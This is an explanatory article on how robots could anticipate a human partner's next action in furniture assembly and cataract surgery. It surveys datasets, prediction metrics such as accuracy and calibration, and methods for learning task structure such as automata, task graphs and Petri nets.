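# Predicting a Human Partner's Next Action in Collaborative Assembly and Surgery

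## What it means to predict a partner's next action

Action anticipation is the problem of predicting what a person will do before they begin. In robotics, it belongs mainly to the study of human–robot collaboration, in which people and machines share a task. Two people who do the same job together many times stop waiting for each other, but machines mostly wait for a command or a change they can detect, leaving the person idle. A machine that could predict its partner's next action could start sooner. The problem is easiest to study in tasks with a known set of steps and some freedom in their order, such as furniture assembly or cataract surgery.

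Suppose a person is assembling a small table. The top lies face down on the floor, one leg is attached, and the person has just lined up the screw of the second leg with its thread. They will screw the leg in next. After that, they might tighten it, leave it loose and reach for the third leg, or rotate the table to bring the next corner closer. A robot helper could pass the third leg or hold the top steady during tightening, but it has to know which action is coming early enough to move and pick something up. It has a few seconds to do this. If it is late, the person fetches the leg and loses little time.

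In cataract surgery, the surgeon breaks up the clouded lens with an ultrasonic probe and suctions out the hard fragments. The surgeon then withdraws the probe and needs another handpiece to rinse and suction away the softer material left behind. The scrub nurse, who hands instruments to the surgeon, should have it ready by then. A machine helping with that job would need to predict the next step and recognize when the current stage is about to end. It would also need to detect complications, because a tear in the back of the lens capsule can call for a different instrument.

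A cataract operation leaves little spare time. The 50 videos that Al Hajj, Lamard and colleagues collected from a hospital in Brest for *CATARACTS* averaged 10 minutes 56 seconds. The thousand operations in *Cataract-1K Dataset for Deep-Learning-Assisted Analysis of Cataract Surgery Videos*, from a clinic in Klagenfurt, averaged about seven minutes.

### The course of a cataract operation

A cataract is a clouding of the eye's natural lens, which sits behind the iris in a thin bag called the capsule. In the usual operation, phacoemulsification, the surgeon breaks up the lens with ultrasound, removes it through a small incision and puts an artificial lens in the empty capsule. The stages below follow Bharat Gurnani's 2022 entry in the clinical reference StatPearls.

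| Stage | What the surgeon does | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| Incisions | Cuts two small side openings and a main opening 2.2 to 3.2 mm wide in the cornea | Fine blade for the sides, keratome (a broader knife) for the main opening |
| Opening the capsule | Tears a round hole about 5 mm across in the front of the bag | Cystotome (a bent needle) or forceps |
| Loosening the lens | Injects saline between the lens and the bag | Hydrodissection cannula |
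| Breaking up and removing the lens | Shatters the hard centre and sucks out the pieces | Ultrasonic (phacoemulsification) handpiece, usually with a chopper in the other hand |
| Clearing what remains | Rinses and sucks out the soft outer material | Irrigation/aspiration handpiece |
| Inserting the artificial lens | Pushes a folded lens through the main opening into the bag | Lens injector |
| Finishing | Removes the protective gel, seals the openings and injects an antibiotic | Irrigation/aspiration handpiece, then a cannula |

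Surgeons perform the steps in nearly the same order but may use different tools. In the clinical study *Association of Systemic and Ocular Comorbidities with Visual Recovery*, the surgeons all worked in much the same way, but some preferred to open the capsule with a cystotome and others with forceps. A helper who knew the operation perfectly but didn't know the surgeon would have to guess which tool the surgeon would use.

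The table leaves out the gel, called viscoelastic, which the surgeon injects through its own cannula to protect the tissue and hold the eye's front chamber open. Surgeons in the same study injected it three times: before opening the capsule, before the ultrasound and before inserting the new lens. The irrigation/aspiration handpiece is also used more than once. In the list of phases and instruments in *OphCLIP* (2024), it clears the lens remains, can polish the capsule, and later removes the gel. Seeing a tool is therefore not enough to identify the stage of the operation. A machine that detects the viscoelastic cannula can't tell whether the next instrument will be a bent needle or a lens injector unless it has kept track of the earlier steps.

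Some tools stay in the eye much longer than others. In the training videos of Al Hajj and colleagues, the ultrasonic handpiece was in use in 15.3% of frames (roughly 100 seconds in an operation of average length), the lens injector in 1.41% (nine seconds) and the main incision knife in 0.70% (five seconds). A helper therefore has plenty of time to prepare while the ultrasound runs, but only about five seconds once the main incision begins.

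All of this describes ultrasound cataract surgery. *CataractCompDetect* (2025) reports in its background that surgeons more often choose manual small-incision surgery where money is short or the eye is a complicated case. In that technique, they remove the lens whole by hand through a slightly larger opening. A machine trained only on ultrasound operations would predict the use of an ultrasound handpiece, which the manual technique doesn't involve.

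### Steps, tool events and predictions

A *step* is one labelled unit of a task. Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi (2024), in *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games*, used recordings from the IKEA ASM dataset of people assembling furniture, with a list of 32 labels, including "pick up leg", "spin leg", "tighten leg" and "flip table". The person who labels a task decides how finely to divide it, and a machine can only predict at that level of detail. For cataract surgery, *Development of a code-free machine learning model* lists ten phases, with a single entry for the incision, while Zisimopoulos, Flouty and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPhase*, list 14 and separate the side incision from the main one.

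In surgery, a convenient unit of prediction is the *tool event*, the moment a tool starts or stops being used. Al Hajj and colleagues counted a tool as in use while it touched the eyeball, and two annotators recorded the times of each first and last contact. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues mark the start of use with a plus sign and the end with a minus sign, so the ultrasound stage ends with "-phacoemulsifier handpiece" and the next stage starts with "+irrigation/aspiration handpiece". With 21 tools, there are 42 possible events. Because the nurse has to pass an instrument some time before it touches the eye, a correct prediction made just before contact comes too late to help.

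*Action recognition* means naming the action a person is performing now. *Anticipation* means predicting an action or tool use before it begins. The two are easily confused because recognition is often the first step in anticipation. Zisimopoulos and colleagues, for example, give predicting the next steps and preparing instruments for them as a reason to recognise phases. Their best network identified the correct phase in 78% of frames across 25 test videos. It made errors when no tool was in view, as happens between phases. These errors matter because a helper most needs to anticipate changes of instrument.

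The *prediction horizon* is how far ahead of an action a machine predicts it, measured in time or in steps. A longer horizon leaves more time to act but makes the prediction more likely to be wrong. The right length depends on how long the help takes to deliver. Fetching a table leg from across the room needs more warning than steadying a table top within reach. Predicting which action comes next is also different from predicting when it will happen. The system in *Probabilistic human action prediction and wait sensitive planning* treats the start and end times of every subtask as uncertain, and chooses the robot's actions by the expected penalty for the waiting they would cause.

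A *task model* describes which steps can follow which. People can write one by hand. One team in the CATARACTS challenge, a contest to detect tools in the Brest videos, programmed its software with the rule that the lens injector cannot appear before either the irrigation/aspiration handpiece or the vitrectomy handpiece (which removes the gel that fills the back of the eye), because the surgeon has to remove the old lens first. The software then discarded any detection of the injector before that point. A program can also learn a task model from recordings, as Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues' program did. Their model is a graph in which the points are stages of the task and the arrows are the actions that lead from one stage to another.

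Where several arrows leave the same point in the task model, the model shows the possible actions but not which one this person will take. A *policy* gives the probability of each next action in each state of the task. It can also make one choice depend on an earlier one, so that someone who started with one tool has, for example, a 90% chance of choosing a particular tool next. A *belief* is the set of probabilities the machine assigns to the policies the person may be following.

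Some invented numbers show how the two combine. Suppose there are two ways of building the table. People who tighten as they go will tighten a leg straight after spinning it in nine times out of ten; people who tighten at the end do so only two times out of ten. If the machine's belief is 0.7 for tightening as you go and 0.3 for tightening at the end, the probability of "tighten leg" as the next step is

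0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

The probability of an action is the sum, over all the policies the person might be following, of the belief in each policy times the probability of the action under that policy. After each step the person takes, the beliefs are updated by Bayes' rule to reflect the new evidence.

### From observation to action

A helping machine runs these parts in a repeating loop. It uses cameras or other sensors to observe what the person is doing and which tools and parts have moved. It then works out where the person is in the task, for example that one table leg is on and the second is nearly on. It predicts the next step, using the task model to identify the possible steps and its belief to estimate how likely each one is. It decides whether the prediction is good enough to act on, given how bad a mistake would be, and then acts or holds still. Acting can mean fetching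 the next tool or, as Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues suggest, protecting the person from a known hazard of the next step.

An error early in the loop affects every later step. If the camera misses a table leg, the machine places the person one step behind, and even a perfect model of their habits predicts the wrong next action. Deciding how to act on a prediction is separate from making it. A probability of 0.69 for "tighten leg" may be enough to justify moving a hand to steady the table, which takes little effort and is easy to undo, but the same probability would be weak justification for putting an instrument into a surgeon's hand.

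The person also sees what the machine did and may change course in response. Acting can also make the machine lose its view of the task, as happened with one of the first robots of this kind.

### Where the idea came from

In *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, Hoffman and Breazeal (2007) objected that robots worked with people in a "stop-and-go fashion". Psychologists had linked smooth joint action to the expectations partners form about each other, and Hoffman and Breazeal wanted a robot that formed similar expectations about its human partner. Hoffman's MIT thesis, *Ensemble*, also takes inspiration from acting theory for how practice makes a team fluent.

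The test bed was a simulated factory in which a person and a robot built carts. The person brought the parts to a workbench. The robot fetched the tool that joined them (a welder, a rivet gun or one of two wrenches) and could see the bench only while standing at it. A reactive robot waited until the parts on the bench required a tool and then fetched it. For each state of the bench, the anticipatory robot counted how often it had needed each tool next. It converted the counts into probabilities and used them to compare the expected time of fetching a tool early with that of waiting.

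With a simulated partner who always followed the cart's floor with its body, waiting was the better choice for the first four rounds, and from the fifth the robot went for the welder in advance. When the partner brought the body only 70% of the time and an axle otherwise, waiting remained the better choice for 12 rounds. The robot had no model of how carts fit together and relied only on what had tended to happen next.

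Hoffman and Breazeal then recruited 32 people, 27 of whom gave usable data, to build ten carts each with one robot or the other. Each person's best time was significantly better with the anticipatory robot. The average time was also better, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. Hoffman and Breazeal attributed this partly to the small number of carts, which is plausible, since many participants spent their first few trying out different building orders and the robot had no consistent pattern to learn from. In a follow-up with a physical robot, *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice*, they found a significant gain in efficiency.

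Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, treat the 2007 work as an early statement of the idea and cite later groups that replicated its main observation. Hoffman is an author of both, so this credit is not entirely impartial. They sort later research into work on inferring a person's intentions and goals (such as "next, attach the red leg to the table"), work on inferring features of the person that affect collaboration, such as fatigue or trust in the robot, and work on predicting how the person will move. They also find that most work on intentions infers only the immediate next action.

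### The next action and the path of the hand

In that scheme, predicting a partner's next step counts as predicting a goal. It is closely related to predicting movement, where the output is a path through space or the next position of a hand. A predicted step is one of a short list of labels and is either right or wrong, whereas a predicted path is a series of positions whose error is measured in centimetres.

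Predicting a person's path and predicting their next action serve different purposes. If the person's hand starts towards the far corner of the table, a good path prediction lets the robot move its arm out of the way. To help, the robot also needs to know whether the hand is going there to tighten a leg or to turn the table, which the path prediction does not include. The next action can be predictable before the hand has moved, from the state of the table and the person's habits. A robot could fetch the third leg on that basis and still bump into the person while delivering it.

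Hoffman and colleagues call the boundary between inferring intentions and predicting motion blurry, and some systems are designed to do both. One system they describe first infers the person's goal and then generates the movement that would reach it. Another first classifies the movement, for instance as reaching or installing, and uses the result to infer the goal.

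## Recordings of furniture assembly and cataract surgery, and how predictions are scored

Researchers usually test a prediction method on recordings of people at work, with every step labelled, rather than by building a robot around it. They hide what comes next and count how often a program predicts it correctly. The two most important collections here are IKEA ASM, for furniture assembly, and CATARACTS, for cataract surgery.

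### IKEA ASM

Ben-Shabat, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The IKEA ASM Dataset*, filmed 48 people assembling a side table, a coffee table, a TV bench and a drawer. They recorded 371 assemblies in five settings, including offices, labs and family homes, with some people working on the floor and others at a table. Three cameras filmed each assembly from the front, the side and above. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk then marked where each action began and ended, using 33 classes that comprise 31 named actions, one class for "other" and one for frames without a label.

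The collection holds 35 hours of video with 16,764 labelled actions of about six seconds each. Both totals seem to count each assembly three times, once per camera. *IMPACT* (Wen, Zaremski and colleagues, 2026) lists the working time as 11.7 hours, but 16,764 six-second actions would take about 28. Dividing by three gives roughly 5,600 separate actions, or 15 per assembly, which is about right for a job that consists mostly of attaching four legs. The collection therefore has only 371 sequences, averaging just under two minutes each, for learning the order in which people work.

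A few actions dominate those sequences. Someone building a simple table picks up a leg, aligns it and spins it in, four times over, and then flips the table once, so three actions make up 12 of the 13 steps. Of the 31 named actions, 15 involve drawer parts and so can occur in only one of the four furniture types. If the clips were spread evenly, each class would have about 508, but Ben-Shabat and colleagues guarantee only 20 for the rarest. A program can therefore ignore the rare actions and still label a large share of frames correctly. Their best network for recognising actions labelled 60% of frames correctly, but only 45% when every class counted equally.

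Ben-Shabat and colleagues split the recordings by room. The 254 training assemblies and the 117 test assemblies come from different rooms, so a camera system can't score well by memorising the background. The same person can appear in both sets, because many people worked in several rooms and separating both rooms and people would have meant discarding much of the data. This overlap matters little for recognising a table leg but a lot for predicting habits, because a program may already have seen how that person builds. They also supply scripts that split the recordings by person instead.

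Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues used the label sequences, about 90 per furniture type, and made their own split of 75% for training and 25% for testing. Their scores are not comparable with scores from the room split.

### CATARACTS

The CATARACTS videos show 50 operations that Al Hajj and colleagues recorded through the surgeon's microscope at Brest University Hospital between January and September 2015. The operations lasted from 6 minutes 23 seconds to 40 minutes 34 seconds. The surgeons listed 21 tools. Two annotators without clinical training labeled the tools in the videos separately. Where they named different tools, they watched the video together and agreed on one. They did not reconcile small differences in timing, and the frames on which they still disagreed count as undecided.

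Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two people (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.997 for the ultrasonic handpiece and 0.630 for the needle holder. If people disagree about when the needle holder touched the eye, a program's timing error for that tool is hard to interpret.

Al Hajj and colleagues divided the videos into training and test sets of 25 each, so that each tool appears in nearly the same number of videos in both. As with furniture, a few labels take up most of the time. The micromanipulator, a fine instrument for the surgeon's other hand, is used in 17.6% of training frames and the irrigation/aspiration handpiece in 14.2%. The biomarker, a marking tool, is used in 0.0168%, or about three seconds across all 25 training videos.

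Other teams have since relabelled the same videos. Zisimopoulos and colleagues (2018) used only the training videos for their work on tools, because the tool labels for the test videos were not public. They also had a doctor and an ophthalmology nurse divide all 50 operations into 14 labelled stages. *Large-scale Self-supervised Video Foundation Model for Intelligent Surgery* (2025) uses a version with 19 stages and a split of 25 training, 5 validation and 20 test videos. Two accuracy figures reported for CATARACTS may therefore come from different tests.

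A single renowned expert performed 48 of the 50 operations in the collection, which limits what anyone can learn from it about anticipation. A surgeon with one year's experience performed one of the other two, and an intern performed the other. A program can't learn from these videos how surgeons' preferences differ, such as whether they open the capsule with a cystotome or forceps. If it finds several "ways of operating", they more likely reflect differences between patients' eyes than between surgeons. One practised expert is probably also easier to predict than a mixed group would be.

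The other problem is that the labels mark when a tool touches the eye, which happens after the handover. If fetching and passing an instrument takes five seconds, a program that names the right tool three seconds before contact is scored as correct, but a helper relying on it would be late. A better label would mark the moment the nurse reaches for the tool. The footage needed for such labels may exist. *AI-Powered Mobile App for Nuclear Cataract Detection*, which surveys public cataract recordings, reports that a second camera filmed the instrument tray at 50 frames per second. The current 21 tool labels come from the microscope video.

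### Newer recordings

Later assembly collections have moved from furniture towards toys and industrial parts. The figures below come from the comparison by Wen and colleagues and count working time once, regardless of the number of cameras.

| Collection | What people build | People | Recordings | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKEA ASM | Furniture | 48 | 371 | 11.7 hours |
| Assembly101 | Toy vehicles | 53 | 362 | 42.8 hours |
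| HA4M | A gear train | 41 | 217 | 5.9 hours |
| HA-ViD | A box of industrial parts | 30 | 1,074 | 29.0 hours |
| IMPACT | An angle grinder | 13 | 112 | 8.0 hours |

HA4M is most similar to IKEA ASM, with different routes through the task but no labelled errors. Sener, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) recorded Assembly101 with a desk rig of twelve cameras, and the recordings include mistakes and corrections. IMPACT's participants could assemble the grinder in several valid orders, and about one labelled segment in seven shows something going wrong, such as the wrong part or tool.

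*HA-ViD* (Zheng, Lee and Lu, 2023) is the most useful of these for studying how habits form. Each person assembled the same three plates 11 or 12 times in a two-hour session, first with only a diagram, then with step-by-step instructions, and finally from memory. Zheng and colleagues labelled each hand separately and marked pauses and errors, but only 609 of the 3,222 videos have these labels.

People often look at a part before they reach for it. In *GAIPAT*, Grand, Pellier and Jambon (2025) recorded where 80 psychology students looked while building figures from Duplo blocks. Some students wore eye-tracking glasses, and others sat or stood in front of fixed trackers. The annotators marked only the moments when fingers touched or released a block, because they found it hard to tell exactly when longer actions began and ended. A screen showed the students which block to take next and where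 to put it, so the recordings can show how far ahead of the hand the eyes move, but not which block a person would have chosen.

The choice of labels can also limit scores. *IndEgo* (2025), a collection of recordings of 20 people doing industrial tasks, had up to three participants label the same three hours of video. Their agreement (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.97 for the main steps but 0.25 for fine actions, which rose to 0.54 after synonyms were merged. One person wrote "pick up device" and then "rotate device" where another wrote "flip device". A program that scores badly on such labels may have predicted the right action under another name.

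Tests also differ in whether they include people whose data was used in training. Wen and colleagues provide one split that holds out people and another that holds out one model of grinder, but they test forecasting only on a random split. *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a test with five people, with a random 80% of each person's data used for training and the rest for testing. This is a reasonable test of a system that will work only with those five people, but it can't show how the system would do with a new colleague.

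Several newer cataract collections include more surgeons. Cataract-101, recorded in Klagenfurt in 2017, has 101 operations by four surgeons at two levels of experience, and *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026) still uses it as a benchmark. It labels ten stages of the operation, so a program can learn from it when a stage ends but not directly which tool the surgeon picks up. *Cataract-LMM* (2025) is the largest set of cataract operations, with 3,000 from two hospitals in Tehran. Only 150 have stage labels, and the project's web page, *Cataract-LMM A Large-Scale Multi-Source Benchmark for Surgical AI Foundation Models*, lists 2,930 of the operations under one hospital. *OphNet*, by Hu and colleagues, covers a much wider range of operations, with 2,278 videos of 66 types of eye surgery and 102 labelled stages.

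*Phase recognition in manual Small-Incision cataract surgery with MS-TCN + +* introduces 105 recordings of manual small-incision operations from Bangalore. *CataractCompDetect* adds another 53 from the same hospital, labelled for complications. Operations with a tear in the back of the lens capsule averaged 50 minutes, compared with 18 for those without complications. A helper would most need good predictions in the longer operations, but the labels list only which complications occurred in each video, not when, so a program can't learn from them what the surgeon reached for after the tear.

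### Recordings without a helper

None of the people in these collections had a machine helping them, and a helper changes the task. If a robot hands over the third table leg, the person no longer picks it up, but a program trained on IKEA ASM will still predict that step. With no machine present, the person recorded is also necessarily an *oblivious partner*, meaning one who chooses actions without regard to what the machine does. A high score on these recordings is therefore no evidence that people will stay oblivious once a robot joins in. IndEgo does include pairs of workers who respond to each other, but both are human.

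For *GoferBot*, Zhuang, Ben-Shabat and colleagues (2023) filmed six more people, each assembling an IKEA table while an operator remotely steered a robot to hand over the parts. They replaced the action label "pick up leg" with "reach" and "grasp", giving eight labels in total.

Six videos can't support much, and these don't show whole assemblies. Each person repeated the separate actions about six times, so a program can't learn a natural order from them. The videos were enough to adapt a recogniser, although it was biased towards "no assembly action" until Zhuang and colleagues scaled that label down. In live trials the recogniser also did worse when people behaved in ways the videos had not covered, such as adjusting their glasses and then reaching for the part.

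### Scoring a prediction

Suppose a program tracks someone building a table and makes five predictions. Each time, it gives a probability for every possible next step and estimates how many seconds will pass before the next step begins. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Last step | Program's favourite | What the person did | Probability given to that | Its rank | Start: predicted / actual |
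|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up leg | Align leg (0.90) | Align leg | 0.90 | 1 | 2 s / 3 s |
| Align leg | Spin leg (0.90) | Spin leg | 0.90 | 1 | 4 s / 4 s |
| Spin leg | Tighten leg (0.60) | Pick up leg | 0.30 | 2 | 8 s / 12 s |
| Pick up leg | Align leg (0.90) | Lay down leg | 0.01 | 6 | 2 s / 5 s |
| Spin leg | Tighten leg (0.60) | Tighten leg | 0.60 | 1 | 8 s / 10 s |

*Top-1 accuracy* is how often the program's top prediction was right, here three times out of five, or 60%. *Top-5 accuracy* is how often the true action was among the program's five most likely predictions, here four times out of five, or 80%. Top-5 makes sense for a helper that can lay out several tools at once, but top-1 is fairer for a robot with one gripper, which has to choose. Top-5 also becomes trivial when the task allows few next steps. If only four actions can follow "spin leg", any program that knows which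 four will score 100% on that step.

The *mean probability given to the true action* is (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.01 + 0.60) / 5 = 0.542. Unlike top-1, it gives some credit for the third prediction, where the program rated tightening most likely but gave picking up the next leg a probability of 0.30. However, it rewards overconfidence, so it needs to be paired with a check on calibration. If a person tightens the leg 60% of the time and picks up the next one 40% of the time, a program that gives exactly those probabilities scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while one that gives tightening a probability of 1 scores 0.60.

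*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. When the program in the table gave its favourite a probability of 0.9, it was right two times out of three, and when it gave 0.6, it was right once out of two. Weighting the two gaps by the number of predictions gives

3/5 × (0.90 − 0.67) + 2/5 × (0.60 − 0.50) ≈ 0.18.

This figure is the *expected calibration error*, and here it means the program was overconfident by about 18 percentage points. Five predictions are far too few to establish that, and a proper test needs hundreds. Calibration matters because a robot may decide whether to act by weighing a probability against the harm a mistake could do, and it will decide badly if the probability is wrong.

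The *error in predicted time* averages two seconds in the example, but this average doesn't show that the program never predicted a time later than the actual one. It helps to report the direction of the error as well as its size, because the robot waits with the part when a prediction is too early, and the person waits when it is too late.

Frequent steps can dominate all of these scores, so many researchers calculate accuracy separately for each class and then average the classes. Zheng and colleagues do this for anticipation. In one of their tests, a program takes the first 30% of a video and predicts the next 10%, which is about ten seconds in a video of average length. Wen and colleagues give a program two steps and have it predict the next five. They score each prediction by *edit distance*, which is based on the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the predicted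 sequence into the real one, and keep the best of five attempts. This measures how close the best attempt came to the real sequence, but a robot has to act before it finds out which attempt was best.

A good score doesn't show that the machine's help would benefit anyone. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* notes that accuracy in recognising the stages of an operation doesn't by itself demonstrate safer surgery or better results for patients.

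### What to compare a score with

Random guessing is a weak baseline for next-action prediction. A random guess among the 33 IKEA ASM classes would be right only 3% of the time, so an accuracy of 60%, or almost any method's result, can look impressive by comparison. Someone who knows even a little about the task can rule out some actions, since a person who has just picked up a table leg isn't about to slide in the bottom of a drawer.

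A program that predicts at every moment what will be happening one second later should be compared with a baseline that assumes nothing will change. If actions last six seconds and follow one another directly, this baseline is right about five times in six. Scores for tool events can also be misleadingly high. If a surgeon used one tool at a time, a program could get every other event right just by predicting that the tool in the eye will come out. A nurse needs to know which tool goes in next, so the "+" events, which mark insertions, should be scored separately.

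*Early Prediction for Physical Human Robot Collaboration in the Operating Room* (2017) also compared its program with people. Participants watched recorded surgery and said whether the surgeon wanted an instrument, and researchers scored their answers the same way as the program's. The program did better than the people early in the surgeon's movement but worse later.

The fairest simple baseline for predicting the next step is to choose the one that most often followed the previous step in the training recordings. For the simple table with four legs, the baseline would predict aligning after picking up a leg, spinning after aligning, and picking up another leg after spinning. It would get 11 of the 12 predictions in that assembly right, or 92%. Real assemblies are less regular, so the baseline would score lower on them, but a method that scores 60% could still do worse than the baseline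 even if it is twenty times better than chance.

The baseline's one mistake is predicting a fifth leg after the fourth. To avoid that, a program has to count the legs already on the table.

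## Learning the structure of a task from recorded sequences

To keep count of the legs, a program needs a task model with a separate state for each stage of the job. Writing one by hand is tedious because it means listing every order in which people might work. In *FlexFringe* (2022), Verwer and Hammerschmidt describe an open-source tool that builds the model from recordings by *state merging*. They apply it to software logs, but it needs only sequences of labels as input. The result is an *automaton*, a graph whose points are states and whose arrows are steps. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues learned the same kind of graph from IKEA ASM and CATARACTS.

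### From four recordings to an automaton

Suppose four people assemble a small table with two wide legs. They attach the legs, tighten them and flip the table, and one of them also fits a shelf. The recordings are invented:

1. attach, tighten, attach, tighten, flip
2. attach, tighten, attach, tighten, fit shelf, flip
3. attach, attach, tighten, tighten, flip
4. attach, attach, tighten, tighten, flip

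The program first builds a *prefix tree*, in which recordings share a path until their steps differ. The number at each point is how many recordings pass through it.

```
start (4)
 └ attach (4)
    ├ tighten (2) ─ attach (2) ─ tighten (2) ┬ flip (1)
    │                                        └ fit shelf (1) ─ flip (1)
    └ attach (2) ─ tighten (2) ─ tighten (2) ─ flip (2)
```

The tree has 12 points and reproduces the recordings exactly, but it allows nothing else. Several of its points describe the same situation. After "attach, tighten, attach" and after "attach, attach, tighten", the table has two legs, one of them tight, and everyone's next step was to tighten the other. The program has no information about tables, but what follows the two points is similar, so it merges them. It also merges the two points that come after the last "tighten", and the three points where recordings end.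 Eight states remain:

| State | Recordings reaching it | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing attached | 4 | attach (4) |
| One leg, loose | 4 | attach (2), tighten (2) |
| One leg, tight | 2 | attach (2) |
| Two legs, both loose | 2 | tighten (2) |
| Two legs, one tight | 4 | tighten (4) |
| Two legs, both tight | 4 | flip (3), fit shelf (1) |
| Shelf fitted | 1 | flip (1) |
| Finished | 4 | none |

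Dividing the counts in each row by their total gives the probability of each next step. The automaton also allows a sequence that nobody recorded: attach, attach, tighten, tighten, fit shelf, flip. Its probability is 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.125. This generalisation is sensible because whether someone wants a shelf doesn't depend on the order in which they tighten the legs.

How similar two states must be is a statistical question. One test in flexfringe, called Alergia, compares the probability of each next step in the two states, p and q. It allows the merge if, for every step,

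|p − q| < √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√m + 1/√n)

Here m and n are the numbers of recordings that reach each state, and α is a setting the user chooses. With α = 0.95, two states with two recordings each may differ by up to 0.86 and still merge. After the last "tighten", one of the two people flipped the table on one branch, and both did on the other. These two states differ by 0.5, so they merge. The states after "attach, tighten" and "attach, attach" differ by 1, so they stay separate.

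At flexfringe's default α of 0.01, the limit for those same points is 2.3. Probabilities can differ by at most 1, so every pair passes and the automaton collapses into a single state. Verwer and Hammerschmidt had this problem with 20 example sequences and raised α to 0.95 to get a useful model. At the default setting, the test needs about 11 recordings per state to separate two states whose next steps are completely different, and about 43 if the difference is 0.5. IKEA ASM has about 90 sequences per type of furniture, so a way of working that one person in ten uses would appear about nine times, too few for the test to reliably separate it from anything else.

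The program could not count legs by comparing only the next step, because everyone's next step is "attach" both when nothing is attached and when one leg is tight. Merging those two states would create a loop in which a person could attach and tighten legs forever. To avoid this, the program follows each merge forward. A state in this kind of automaton can have only one outgoing arrow for each step, so merging two states also means merging the states that their shared steps lead to. Following "attach, tighten" from both states eventually leads to one state where people attach another leg and another where they flip the table or fit a shelf. These states fail the test, so the program undoes the whole merge.

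The program tries merges working outward from the start state. It keeps a set of settled states and compares each state one step beyond them with every settled state. If any of them match, it merges the new state with the best match. Otherwise, it adds the new state to the settled set. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) describes the same search in another software library.

### How branching limits prediction

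The automaton also shows how accurately the next step can be predicted from structure alone. In a state with one exit, the next step is certain. In a state with several, the best strategy is to always predict the most common one. On the four recordings, this gives 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 18 correct predictions out of 21, or 86%. No program that uses only the state can do better on these recordings.

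The limit can be much lower, for example when people attach a table's four legs in random order and each label names the corner ("attach front left leg"). Four next actions are equally likely before the first leg, so no model of structure alone can exceed 25% accuracy. The limit rises to 33% for the second leg, 50% for the third and 100% for the last, an average of 52%. If every label were just "attach leg", all four predictions would be certain. That label is enough for a robot that hands over identical legs, but a robot that has to hold the correct part of the table steady needs to know the corner.

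Adding information that the states leave out can raise this limit, but collecting more recordings can't. Suppose that each person starts at a random corner and then works round the table, half of them clockwise and half anticlockwise. A model that keeps track of the order of the corners would predict the first corner correctly 25% of the time, the second 50% of the time, and the last two every time, an average of 69%. Similarly, knowing which surgeon is operating could help a model predict the choice between a cystotome and forceps in cataract surgery.

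### Steps that people can do in any order

Automata are poor at representing steps that can be done in any order. With four named corners, the model needs a state for every combination of legs already attached, or 2⁴ = 16 states. Ten screws would need 1,024 states, and most of those combinations would appear in few recordings or none.

When Verwer and Hammerschmidt learned an automaton from logs of HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines and runs several operations at once, the automaton became very wide, and some of its states had little data behind them. If three steps appear in the orders abc, cba, bac and cab, their program doesn't infer that acb is also possible, although a person would guess so immediately. Other kinds of task model avoid the problem by representing ordering rules directly.

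| Model | What goes in | What comes out | What people usually write by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | Recorded sequences | States, arrows and probabilities | The step labels and the merging settings |
| Task graph | Recorded sequences, preferably without mistakes | Which steps must come before which | The step labels |
| Petri net | A description of the task | A compact model of every allowed order | The whole net |
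| Hierarchical task model | A description of the task | A tree of subtasks with rules about order | The whole tree |

Seminara, Farinella and Furnari (2025), in *Task Graph Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Procedural Activity Understanding in Egocentric Videos*, look for the task graph that makes the recorded sequences most probable. Each arrow in the graph runs from a step to one of its preconditions, a step that must come first. In the simplest version, they assume that a person chooses at random among the steps whose preconditions are complete.

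In the example with the four named legs, the flip requires all four. A recording that follows this rule has probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 × 1 = 1/24. A graph without rules allows the five steps in any order, so it gives the same recording probability 1/120. Each recording is therefore five times as likely under the rule. A graph with the extra rule that the front left leg comes first gives probability 1/6 to recordings that start there and zero to all others, so a single recording that starts with another leg is enough to reject that graph. But if everyone in a small set of recordings happens to start at the front left, the method will learn a rule that doesn't exist.

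Trying every possible graph would take too long, so Seminara and colleagues replace strict rules with weights between 0 and 1 and adjust them gradually. The probability of a step is the total weight of its links to completed steps, divided by the sum of these totals for all the steps not yet done. Suppose "flip" is linked to each of the four legs with a weight of 0.25, while each leg is linked only to the start, with a weight of 1. After one leg is done, "flip" has a total of 0.25 and each of the three remaining legs has a total of 1, so the probability of "flip" is 0.25 / 3.25, or 8%, although the step is impossible until all four legs are done. When the weights have settled, the program discards the weak links and breaks any circular ones, leaving a graph that a person can read and correct.

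*Action Dynamics Task Graphs for Learning Plannable Representations of Procedural Tasks* (Mao, Desai and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler graph, with one point per step and an arrow wherever one step directly followed another in any recording. For the two-legged table, arrows would run from "attach" to "tighten" and from "tighten" to "flip", so the graph would allow flipping the table with only one leg on. Mao and colleagues compensate with a neural network that also takes the earlier steps as input.

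A Petri net has *places*, which hold tokens, and *transitions*, which here stand for steps. A step is possible when every place leading into it holds a token, and carrying it out moves tokens to the places that follow. With four named legs, each leg has its own transition, and "flip" requires a token from each of those transitions. Ten screws need ten transitions rather than 1,024 states. If the legs are interchangeable, one place holding four tokens can count them.

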